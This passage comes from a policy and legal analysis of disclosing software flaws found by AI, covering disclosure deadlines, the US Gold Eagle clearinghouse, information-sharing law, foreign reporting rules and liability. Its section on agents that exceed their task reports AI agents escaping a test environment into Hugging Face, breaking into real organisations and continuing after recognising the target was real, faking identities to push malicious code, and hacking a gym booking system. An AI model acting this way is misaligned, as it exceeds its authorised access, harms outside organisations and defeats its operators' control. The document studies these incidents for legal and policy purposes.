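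Vendors raised similar concerns with Project Zero while it was drafting the policy. They warned that an abrupt change would expose unfixed flaws. They also expected that engineers would fix Project Zero's bugs before more serious ones reported by finders who set no deadline, and that some vendors would decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. In response, Project Zero chose to phase in the change over more than a year. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Ivan Milenkovic of the security firm Qualys called the objection fair but said "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline".

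Volunteers have fewer ways to speed up patching. The researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure windows* that software maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". The backlog of unpatched flaws in open-source projects supports his warning.

If projects like these miss well over a fifth of their deadlines, a strict 30-day rule would expose more flaws than it protects, even if each flaw had a 20% chance of being rediscovered each month. The rule makes more sense for a company with paid engineers and automatic updates, which can meet the deadline and would otherwise have less reason to hurry.

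### More time for overload, less for severity

Giving an overloaded project more time shifts the risk to its users, who don't know the flaw exists and can't do anything about it. A finder can limit this risk by asking for something in return, such as a date for the fix or a temporary workaround. Anthropic requires signs of progress before it grants its 14-day extension. If a maintainer never replies, more time is unlikely to help. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says hard-to-reach vendors often become easier to reach after a finder has published a flaw or two without their involvement.

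Anthropic also gives projects time that its deadline doesn't show. The deadline starts when Anthropic sends a report, and it tries to agree on a pace with the maintainers before sending a project many findings. If it holds a confirmed flaw for four months and then sets a 30-day deadline, the flaw can stay secret for five months. At 20% a month, the chance of rediscovery over that time is 67%. Pacing is still easier on maintainers than sending every report at once, but a finder that uses it should publish how long it holds confirmed flaws, because a 30-day deadline understates how long they stay secret.

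Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether severe flaws should have shorter deadlines. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. That is probably true when a model searches a whole program and reports everything it finds. But attackers choose which of their findings to use, and a flaw that lets them take over a machine is more useful to them than one that crashes it. A maintainer who can't fix everything in a month should fix the takeover flaws first, and a shorter deadline for those flaws encourages that.

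Project Zero also differs from Anthropic in reporting only flaws of substantial severity, so it has less need to sort them. Anthropic reports many lesser flaws and needs some way to tell maintainers which ones can wait.

However, a deadline based on severity depends on how the flaw is rated. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gains 15 days. Claude's ratings are inflated, so the maintainer will often be right. But if the maintainer rates a serious flaw too low, users are exposed to it for two more weeks.

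### What to publish and whom to tell first

The purpose of publishing technical details after the patch is to protect people who install updates slowly. This protects them only from attackers who can't work out the flaw from the patch, and AI is reducing the number of such attackers. The delay also deprives defenders of information they could use to detect attacks, check that the fix works, or decide which patches to install first. Project Zero points out that attackers have the resources to analyse a patch in depth and most defenders don't.

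Anthropic's 30-day wait is still reasonable if the patch comes with a clear warning. Users need to know straight away that the update fixes a security flaw, which versions are affected and how serious the flaw is, but few need a working exploit that week. Saying nothing about the flaw is harder to justify, because it misleads administrators while attackers can still find the flaw by reading the code.

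A finder can also announce a flaw's existence before there is a patch. Since July 2025, Project Zero has named the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of sending a report. Willis (2025) introduced this as a trial, and the new policy keeps it. Project Zero hopes the early notice will help companies that build on other people's software prepare for a fix. It has argued that the notice doesn't help attackers, because all complex software has flaws.

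That assumption was safer when a search took an expert weeks. Now someone with a capable model can point it at the named product, knowing from the notice that there is something to find. The notice adds little risk for a popular browser, because attackers are already searching it. For an obscure product, it could prompt the first serious search and put that product's users at risk.

The other option is to give selected users the details privately. CERT/CC may tell anyone it trusts who can help with the solution, including vendors, outside experts, its sponsors and critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk. Athena's members get repaired software 30 days before disclosure. A power company can use that time to protect a system it can't quickly update.

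By default, Project Zero refuses requests for early details from organisations affected by a flaw. In its experience, sharing details under embargo increased the risk of leaks, slowed patches and led to inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A leak puts everyone who wasn't given the details at risk, and if the patch is already finished, giving some organisations a month's notice may also delay it by a month for other users.

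Early notice is easiest to justify when the recipient can act before a patch exists, such as by disconnecting a vulnerable machine or blocking the traffic that triggers the flaw. An organisation that can only wait for the patch gains little from knowing sooner, and telling it adds another way the details could leak.

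## Sharing findings with governments and other defenders

After telling a software's maker about a flaw, a finder can also tell a government, other participants or the organisations that run the software. They may be able to help, for example by checking the flaw or shielding a system until the patch arrives. But any of them could leak the report, and a government with spies and military hackers could exploit the flaw itself. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a report before the patch is ready. If the finder tells the maker and 30 power companies, the chance of a leak is about 27%. If only five of those companies can do anything without a patch, telling just the maker and those five lowers the chance to about 6%.

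### The US clearinghouse

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, with voluntary participation from AI companies and infrastructure operators. The Treasury must consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate who searches which software, find and check flaws, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches.

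The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on July 14. It is part of the Treasury and has support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The Treasury's statements suggest an early emphasis on financial institutions, as National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* points out.

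Gold Eagle also looks for flaws itself. A senior official said it would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Government and industry engineers would then check the findings, rank them and work on fixes. The administration didn't name the participating companies at the launch, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that Anthropic had said it would be one of them.

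Press reports from the launch mention a platform called VINTS, which officials developed with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. VINTS is probably a garbled name for VINCE, the platform CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure, so finders needn't look for a second place to send reports. The Record and CyberScoop give the full name of VINTS as the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, which is VINCE's full name, and Cybersecurity Dive calls the Gold Eagle platform VINCE.

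In mid-August, CISA added an intake tool, also called Gold Eagle. According to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, the tool checks AI-assisted reports and removes duplicates. If a report meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure, the tool opens a case in VINCE. CISA wants people to keep sending traditional reports straight to VINCE, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). A bank that finds 200 flaws with Mythos would use Gold Eagle, while a researcher who finds one flaw by hand would use VINCE. A hospital under attack should instead use CISA's separate channels for incidents.

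Neither the White House statement nor the accounts of CISA's tool explain how Gold Eagle ranks flaws. CISA's rules for civilian federal agencies offer a clue, since they prioritize flaws with a demonstrable risk of exploitation. Deadlines for the most dangerous flaws are as short as three days, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

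Gold Eagle is meant to send checked findings to software makers, system operators and federal agencies. A leak could do the most damage at this step, because many organisations would receive reports about software they don't maintain. In July, the administrators were still building a way to distribute findings without leaks.

Officials said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no count of reports or fixes. Accounts of the August tool contain no count either. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Removing duplicates would help maintainers too, but Akrites and Athena, the two industry coalitions launched in June, already do that. Unless the three compare their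 lists, a maintainer could receive a report of the same flaw from each.

### What the 2015 act protects

Gold Eagle relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Before Congress passed it, company lawyers often advised against sharing information about threats because they feared lawsuits and antitrust claims. Lawfare notes that these fears discouraged sharing even where the legal risk may not have been real.

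The main protections, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describe, are these:

- A company has a defence against lawsuits over information it shares in the way the act allows.
- Competitors can share such information with one another without breaking antitrust law.
- Nobody can get the information from the government through a public-records request.
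- Regulators can't use what a company shares with the federal government to take enforcement action against it.
- The company keeps its legal privilege and its rights in proprietary information.

The act applies to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Its definition of an indicator includes a security vulnerability, so a report can qualify even if nobody has exploited the flaw. The company must remove personal information before sharing a report.

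The antitrust protection matters because Gold Eagle wants companies to avoid searching the same software. An agreement between two rival security firms on who will search which product could worry a cautious antitrust lawyer, because it divides work between competitors. The act doesn't mention AI, so lawyers also have to judge how far it covers such an agreement.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says the protection from lawsuits is stronger for information sent through designated Homeland Security channels. CISA is part of Homeland Security, so a company would be wise to send its report through CISA's official intake instead of emailing a contact at the Treasury, even though the Treasury houses Gold Eagle.

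### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress passed the act with a ten-year term. It lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. Congress then extended it to the end of September. At Gold Eagle's launch, an official called on Congress to renew the act and warned that "without that reauthorization, this effort is fundamentally challenged". Congress avoided a third lapse by extending the act to December 11 in a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

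A longer renewal has support in both parties. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House's annual defence bill includes an extension through 2035 and a definition of AI. On July 14, the day Gold Eagle launched, the Senate failed to open debate on its own defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

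In early December, negotiators were discussing another stopgap funding bill, which would last into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. The bill would renew the act only if Congress again included an extension.

The official's warning may be overstated for companies that already share information. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange intelligence on attacks, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. But he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more, and a new clearinghouse needs those organisations.

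The earlier lapses also came before Gold Eagle existed. They mostly tested the sharing of information such as the addresses of malicious websites, which is less sensitive than a report of an unpatched flaw in a customer's product. Another lapse would probably discourage cautious companies from sending flaw reports in bulk, but it wouldn't stop a finder from privately reporting a flaw to the software's maker.

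Renewing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 won't by itself get companies to share information. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), from Congress's auditor, found that the act had helped information sharing. But Wiley Rein's *CISA 2015 Reauthorization* says companies have underused it, partly because they still worry about liability and get little of value from agencies in return. Companies might be more willing to share with Gold Eagle if it sends checked findings and fixes back to those that report flaws. If the act lapses, participants could rely on contracts with the government, as Wiley Rein suggests. These contracts could promise confidentiality but couldn't exempt competitors from antitrust law.

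### Agencies that may want to keep a flaw

An intelligence agency can use an unpatched flaw to break into a foreign government's computers until the target installs a patch. The NSA, which the Treasury must consult about Gold Eagle, spies on foreign targets and also helps defend American systems. The day after Gold Eagle launched, the NSA joined CISA and British, Dutch and Japanese bodies in publishing advice on how software makers should handle reports from outside researchers, according to Inside Privacy.

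In the best-known case of an agency keeping a flaw secret, the NSA reportedly used a flaw in Windows for years before someone stole its exploit and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack used the exploit to disrupt hospitals in Britain and businesses in many countries.

US agencies decide whether to keep a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The charter that the White House published in November 2017 sets out these steps:

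1. An agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. It recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, they try to settle the matter among themselves within another seven.
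4. If they can't, a board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. Its members include the Treasury, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense and the CIA.
5. An agency that disputes the decision can take it to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders every year.

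The agencies compare the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement with the risk to users, companies and relations with other countries. They also consider how likely someone else is to find it. They can choose a middle course, such as distributing a workaround without explaining the flaw.

Whether this process covers a flaw reported by a private firm depends largely on whether the maker already knows about it. The charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the maker is aware of it, so telling the maker first keeps the flaw out of the process. The agencies then don't decide whether to disclose the flaw, but they also don't review whether one of them may use it before users install the patch. It is less clear whether the process applies when Gold Eagle receives a report before the maker does, and neither the executive order nor the White House's launch statement mentions the process.

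Agencies may use information shared under the 2015 act only for listed purposes, mainly to protect systems, identify threats and flaws, and investigate or prevent certain serious harms. Ordinary spying isn't on the list, but preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm is, and an agency could interpret that broadly. If the act lapses, these limits presumably won't cover reports sent during the lapse.

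Critics have proposed stronger safeguards. In a 2016 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, former White House officials Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake recommended moving the secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security and publishing an annual report. A 2017 bill, the PATCH Act, would have written the process into law and made Homeland Security its chair, but Congress didn't pass it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, but didn't say how many they kept secret.

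AI makes the existing process look slow. If other people rediscover 2% of secret flaws each month, a flaw that an agency keeps secret for a year has a 22% chance of being found by someone else. At 20% a month, the chance is 93%, so an annual review would come too late for most flaws. A board that normally meets once a month also can't discuss thousands of findings one by one.

For private reports, a simple rule would work better than a faster board. The government could promise in writing that every flaw sent to Gold Eagle will be reported to the software's maker and that no agency will use it for spying or attack. It could also record who opens each report and let an inspector outside the intelligence agencies check that record. Intelligence agencies would lose little, because they can use AI models to look for flaws themselves, and what they find would still go through the equities process.

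### Compulsory reporting in Europe and China

American companies can choose whether to tell the government about a flaw. The closest US requirement will cover attacks rather than flaws. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* describes a proposed rule that would require about 316,000 infrastructure operators and other organisations to report serious incidents. The White House budget office has been reviewing the final rule since October 1. The EU and China already require software makers to report flaws, under very different conditions.

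| | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Gold Eagle | Nothing; reporting is voluntary | None | CISA and the Treasury |
| US, proposed incident rule | Serious cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | CISA |
| EU, Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Flaws in its products that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for details | A national response team and ENISA |
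| China, 2021 rules on product vulnerabilities | Any flaw in its products, exploited or not | Two days | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |

The EU's reporting duty has applied since September 11, 2026. A maker must report a flaw only if it has reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has exploited it. If Mythos finds a flaw in a European company's router and nobody is exploiting it, the company has no duty to report it. Once attacks begin, the company must send a first warning within a day, even if it has no patch, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. The national response team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, but can delay this for security reasons.

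In 2023, while the EU was drafting the law, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that it would give governments a store of unpatched flaws that spies could misuse or thieves could steal. They asked for a ban on using the reports for intelligence or attack, and for reporting to begin only after a fix was available. Limiting the reporting duty to exploited flaws reduces the danger, since at least one attacker already knows about each flaw, but a leak could still reveal it to many more.

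China's rule creates a much larger store of flaws. Makers must report every flaw in their products within two days of learning of it, usually long before they have a patch. As AI models find more flaws, the ministry will receive more of them. In a 2023 Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how these reports can reach China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. The rule also forbids sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker, which makes it hard for Chinese researchers to work with foreign coalitions such as Akrites.

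A foreign finder who reports a flaw to a Chinese maker should therefore assume that the Chinese government will have it two days later. The finder should usually still report it, because keeping the flaw from the maker would leave its customers exposed indefinitely. If the flaw also affects other companies' products, the finder can tell all of the makers at the same time, or tell the others slightly earlier if they can patch quickly. The finder should send any proposed fix with the report, to shorten the period in which the ministry knows about the flaw and users have no patch.

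### What participants share with one another

Participants can safely share much of what they learn. For example, Cloudflare published its finding that a second AI agent helps filter out false alarms. Any security team can use that advice, and it doesn't reveal any unfixed flaws. Participants can also tell one another which versions of a project they have searched and with which model, so that others can search something else.

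Comparing the findings themselves is harder. Anthropic's public ledger identifies each finding by a hash, but two finders who describe the same flaw in different words will produce different hashes. They could hash a standard entry, such as the project's name and the faulty function, but an attacker could then hash every function in the project and see which ones match. For now, participants who want to remove duplicates have to show their reports to a coordinator they trust.

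Akrites and Athena both do this, and members of both coalitions have access to restricted models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Everyone can install the fixes that come through Akrites, but non-members, such as a regional hospital, have to wait for Athena's.

Industry groups can help reach organisations outside these coalitions. The Congressional Research Service describes how companies in a sector can exchange threat information and have their industry group pass it to the government under the act's protections. Such a group could also send a workaround to hospitals or water companies without access to a restricted model, which would need to know which setting to change but not which line of code is faulty.

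### What to send, to whom and when

A recipient that can't do anything before there is a patch can wait for the public notice. In most cases this leads to the following choices:

| What to send | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| The full report, with a fix if there is one | The maker or maintainer | As soon as someone has confirmed the flaw; less serious flaws at an agreed pace |
| The full report | A coordinator such as CERT/CC, or CISA through VINCE | If the maker doesn't answer, or if the flaw affects many makers |
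| Large batches of AI findings | Akrites for open-source software, or Gold Eagle | If the finder can't check or deliver them itself |
| The exploit | The engineers who have to test the fix | When they ask for it |
| A workaround | Operators that can apply it | As soon as someone has tested it |
| Evidence of an attack | The maker, the national cyber agency and the operators at risk | Immediately, and within any legal deadline |
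| Search methods and lessons | Other participants, then the public | At any time, after removing details of unfixed flaws |

A finder that uses Gold Eagle should tell the maker first if it can, to save time and keep the flaw out of the equities process. It should also ask for written terms covering which agencies will see the report and what they may do with it.

Workarounds can reveal the flaw they protect against. If a finder advises operators to turn off one named feature, an attacker who sees the advice learns where to search, and with a capable model may need only hours to find the flaw. Advice to block all outside connections to a device reveals very little, so a finder can send it widely. The finder should give more specific advice only to operators that would suffer serious harm from an attack and can't simply disconnect the device.

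## Legal responsibility

The 2015 act protects companies that share information about a flaw, but it doesn't cover who is liable when an attacker uses one. That depends on laws about computer misuse, negligence, contracts and defective products. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws with human hackers and conventional software in mind. The laws are fairly clear about researchers, but much less clear about AI agents that break into computers without anyone telling them to.

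### The researcher

The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. People who suffer a loss can also sue. Researchers can search open-source code on their own machines without accessing anyone else's computer, but they need a bank's permission to test its live website. Approval for Anthropic's Red Team Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Red doesn't give them that permission, because an AI developer can't authorise access to systems it doesn't own.

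In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* says this turned a long-standing informal position into policy. Under the definition quoted in Legal News, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to make products of the kind tested, or their users, safer.

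The policy offers limited protection. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) reports that lawyers still advised caution, because researchers can't use the policy as a defence in court and it doesn't prevent civil suits. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors. The department has archived its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, with a warning that the information may be outdated, so researchers should check the current rules before relying on the policy.

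Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten AI bills in seven states. Four of the bills have become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that the bills don't make researchers liable for anything, but they also contain no safe harbour for authorised research with a frontier model. A safe harbour is a rule that protects people who meet set conditions.

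The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. Michigan's bill covers any attack "assisted by" a model, whether or not the system's owner agreed to the access. California's law and several others cover attacks in which a model acts without meaningful human oversight. This excludes work a person directs but could include an automated scanner that has permission. Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes authorised tests.

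Most of the bills apply only to disasters that cause more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Disclose.io still expects developers to refuse more ambiguous requests, because they have to reduce the risk of cyberattacks but don't have to help researchers. It calls this an inference, and Anthropic's decision to relax its safeguards for verified users in October, after all four laws had passed, is some evidence against it. Developers may still refuse more ambiguous requests from researchers who can't get verified.

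### The software maker

American law sets no general deadline for fixing a software flaw, but regulators have sometimes acted against companies that handle reports of flaws badly. In 2013, the phone maker HTC settled Federal Trade Commission charges that partly concerned its lack of a process for receiving such reports. Customers who lose money because of a flaw usually have to sue for breach of contract or negligence.

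Software contracts often limit what a customer can recover, sometimes to a year's fees. Someone suing for negligence must prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. A dated report from a finder shows when the maker knew about the flaw, which is often hard to prove otherwise. But many American courts don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a patient injured by a software flaw has a better chance than a company that lost a week's sales. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act expressly rules out civil suits under the act for negligent software design.

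The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further than this by regulating how makers handle flaws. Its duty to report exploited flaws already applies. From December 11, 2027, when its main requirements take effect, makers will also have to fix flaws "without delay" and provide security updates during a product's support period. Regulators will be able to fine them up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act doesn't define "without delay" in days, so regulators and courts will have to decide whether a maker with 200 flaws found by AI may take longer to fix them than a maker with only two.

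The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control. If a criminal exploited the flaw, that doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they don't use exclusively for work. A hospital, for example, can't use it to recover lost income. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into a commercial product can be liable for a flaw in it. This places the cost on the company, which can pay for repairs, and gives it a reason to help the volunteers.

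### The developer of the model

Suppose a participant uses a restricted model to attack a hospital. The participant is liable, but the hospital may also want to sue the developer, which probably has more money. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) if the courts consider AI socially useful. The hospital would then have to show that the developer was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding the model.

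The hospital could also argue that the model's design was defective. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that courts will ask whether a safer design was feasible. Restricted-access programmes provide unusually good evidence about this, because the developer runs the same model with several levels of safeguards. In Anthropic's test, Defense Access blocked most attacks and Red Team Access blocked none. If the attacker had Red Team Access, the hospital could argue that Anthropic should have kept them on Defense Access. Anthropic would reply that stricter safeguards also stop legitimate testers, and point to the evidence it had required from the applicant.

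If the attacker used a stolen account, the hospital would have to show that the developer should have foreseen and prevented the theft. This became easier to show after April 2026, when contractors gained access to Mythos Preview through a supplier. The hospital would also have to show that the stolen access made a difference to the outcome. The developer could answer that the attacker would have succeeded with a free open-weight model, which may well be true if the software was badly protected.

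A developer may also know about flaws it hasn't reported, as Anthropic does. American law generally doesn't require people to warn strangers about dangers they didn't create, so someone harmed through one of these flaws would have a weak claim. The victim could argue that by taking on finding and reporting flaws, Anthropic took on a duty to do so carefully. They would still need to prove that an earlier report would have led to a patch, and that they would have installed it before the attack. The dates in Anthropic's public ledger might help prove part of this.

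### Agents that exceed their task

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 700 of 1,200 agents allegedly took part. The incident led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that its models had broken into a total of three real organisations in six of those runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 2026).

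Soon afterwards, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent created false identities to persuade an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI wrote in its technical paper, which Willison quotes, that the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

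None of the outside organisations had authorised access, but the operators had made different choices:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hacking tests | Break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information | Solve a cybersecurity challenge |
| Internet access | One restricted link, which the agents exploited to get out | On by mistake, after a misunderstanding with the testing partner, Irregular | On deliberately |
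| Filters against misuse | Reduced or off | Off | Off |
| Result | Break-in at Hugging Face | Break-ins at three organisations | No known break-in |
| Who might have to pay | OpenAI | Anthropic, perhaps with Irregular | Nobody, unless someone shows a loss |

Anthropic's account provides much of what a negligence claim would need. In the worst case, a model took login details, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and carried on after recognising that the target was real. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access but hadn't limited where they could search. It concedes that checking every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but this describes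 how it is repairing its processes and doesn't accept legal liability. A contract between Anthropic and Irregular could divide the cost between them, but it wouldn't bind the three organisations.

AISI caused the least known damage, although it had the most reason to expect trouble. It deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off their misuse filters, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. AISI's agents took unsanctioned action in about 8% of runs, so it is now harder for operators of similar tests to claim that such behavior surprised them.

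Participants can become operators in this sense too. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The gym hadn't authorised this, although the user had authorised a booking. A participant whose agent moves from the participant's network into a supplier's would be in a similar position, with much more at stake.

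### Whether an agent's break-in is a crime

According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a person who knowingly did what these agents did would be committing a crime. No American court has decided how to judge intent when an AI agent breaks into a computer system. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and an outside connection could amount to recklessness, which one part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes.

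One difficulty with this argument is that this part of the act requires intentional access, even though it covers damage caused recklessly. OpenAI can say that it meant its agents to stay in the test environment.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the case differs from the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and led to the conviction of its author, Robert Morris. The difference is that Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, though not to do so much damage. Cohen and colleagues also cite a civil case against Porsche over a faulty remote update, but Porsche deliberately sent that update to its customers' cars.

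Prosecutors would have a stronger case if they could show that a company knew its agents were escaping and carried on. Executive Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to prioritize computer-misuse cases involving AI. The order may lead to more investigations, but it can't change what prosecutors have to prove.

British law may have a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not cover negligently or recklessly releasing a system that could cause real harm online, and Mishcon de Reya asks in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* whether this should be an offence.

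### The cases against OpenAI

Civil cases have moved faster. On September 29, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The group says OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, and it wants a court order forbidding unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents. It isn't asking for damages, and Hugging Face isn't a party to the suit. The group says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

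The complaint relies partly on AB 316, a California law that stops companies from arguing that their AI caused harm on its own. The law doesn't establish liability, and a company can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly to blame. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic also considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

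Fifteen states have also demanded answers from OpenAI, and Alabama issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it misled the public about its safety and that its testing is a public nuisance. California defines a public nuisance as something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. To decide the nuisance claim, the court would have to weigh the danger of the tests against their value to society. The claim doesn't require proof that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

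Bonta refers to 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, these are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed attacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

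California wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. Eighty violations would cost each defendant up to $200,000. If the court counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack, the penalty would be up to $42.5 million per defendant. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

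### A flaw that nobody patches

Suppose a power company in a restricted-access programme tests its own copy of a supplier's remote-login software and finds a serious flaw. It tells the supplier the same day. The supplier acknowledges the report but releases neither a patch nor a workaround. Sixty days after the report, an attacker who found the flaw independently uses it to shut down a hospital that runs the same software. The hospital loses $2 million, and a patient suffers lasting harm because treatment comes late.

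The attacker is responsible for all of it but will probably never pay. The victims would look to the supplier:

| Who claims | Legal basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, US | Contract | A limit on damages |
| Hospital, US | Negligence | Courts often reject claims for purely financial loss |
| Patient, US | Negligence | Proving that the delay was unreasonable and caused the harm |
| Hospital, EU | Contract or national negligence law | The same limit, and rules that vary by country |
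| Patient, EU | Product Liability Directive | Proving that the defect caused the harm; the software must have gone on the market after December 9, 2026 |

If the hospital pays $50,000 a year and its contract limits damages to one year's fees, it recovers at most 2.5% of its loss. The patient never signed that contract, so the limit doesn't apply to the patient's claim.

The supplier would argue that 60 days is reasonable, since finders have commonly allowed 90. Project Zero's figures support this only partly, because they don't show how many vendors need more than 60 days. The argument will weaken as finders adopt 30-day deadlines, because courts often consider an industry's normal practice when they decide what was reasonable, even though those deadlines aren't law. The supplier's failure to offer even a workaround would be harder to defend.

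The power company has no general duty to warn the supplier's other customers, so telling the supplier was probably enough. But it does need to protect its own systems. If the attacker had struck the power company instead, the power company's customers could have used its report to the supplier to show that it had known about the danger for 60 days.

Publishing the details would increase the power company's legal risk. If it published them on day 45 and the attacker learned of the flaw that way, the hospital might sue it too. The company could point out that CERT/CC uses the same deadline, which would help show reasonable care but wouldn't guarantee a win in court. It should keep the report, the supplier's replies and a record of why it chose the date.

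The model's developer faces little legal risk in this case, because its model only helped a customer find a flaw that already existed. The risk would be greater if the attacker had taken the power company's report from the developer's logs.

### Safe harbours, duties and insurance

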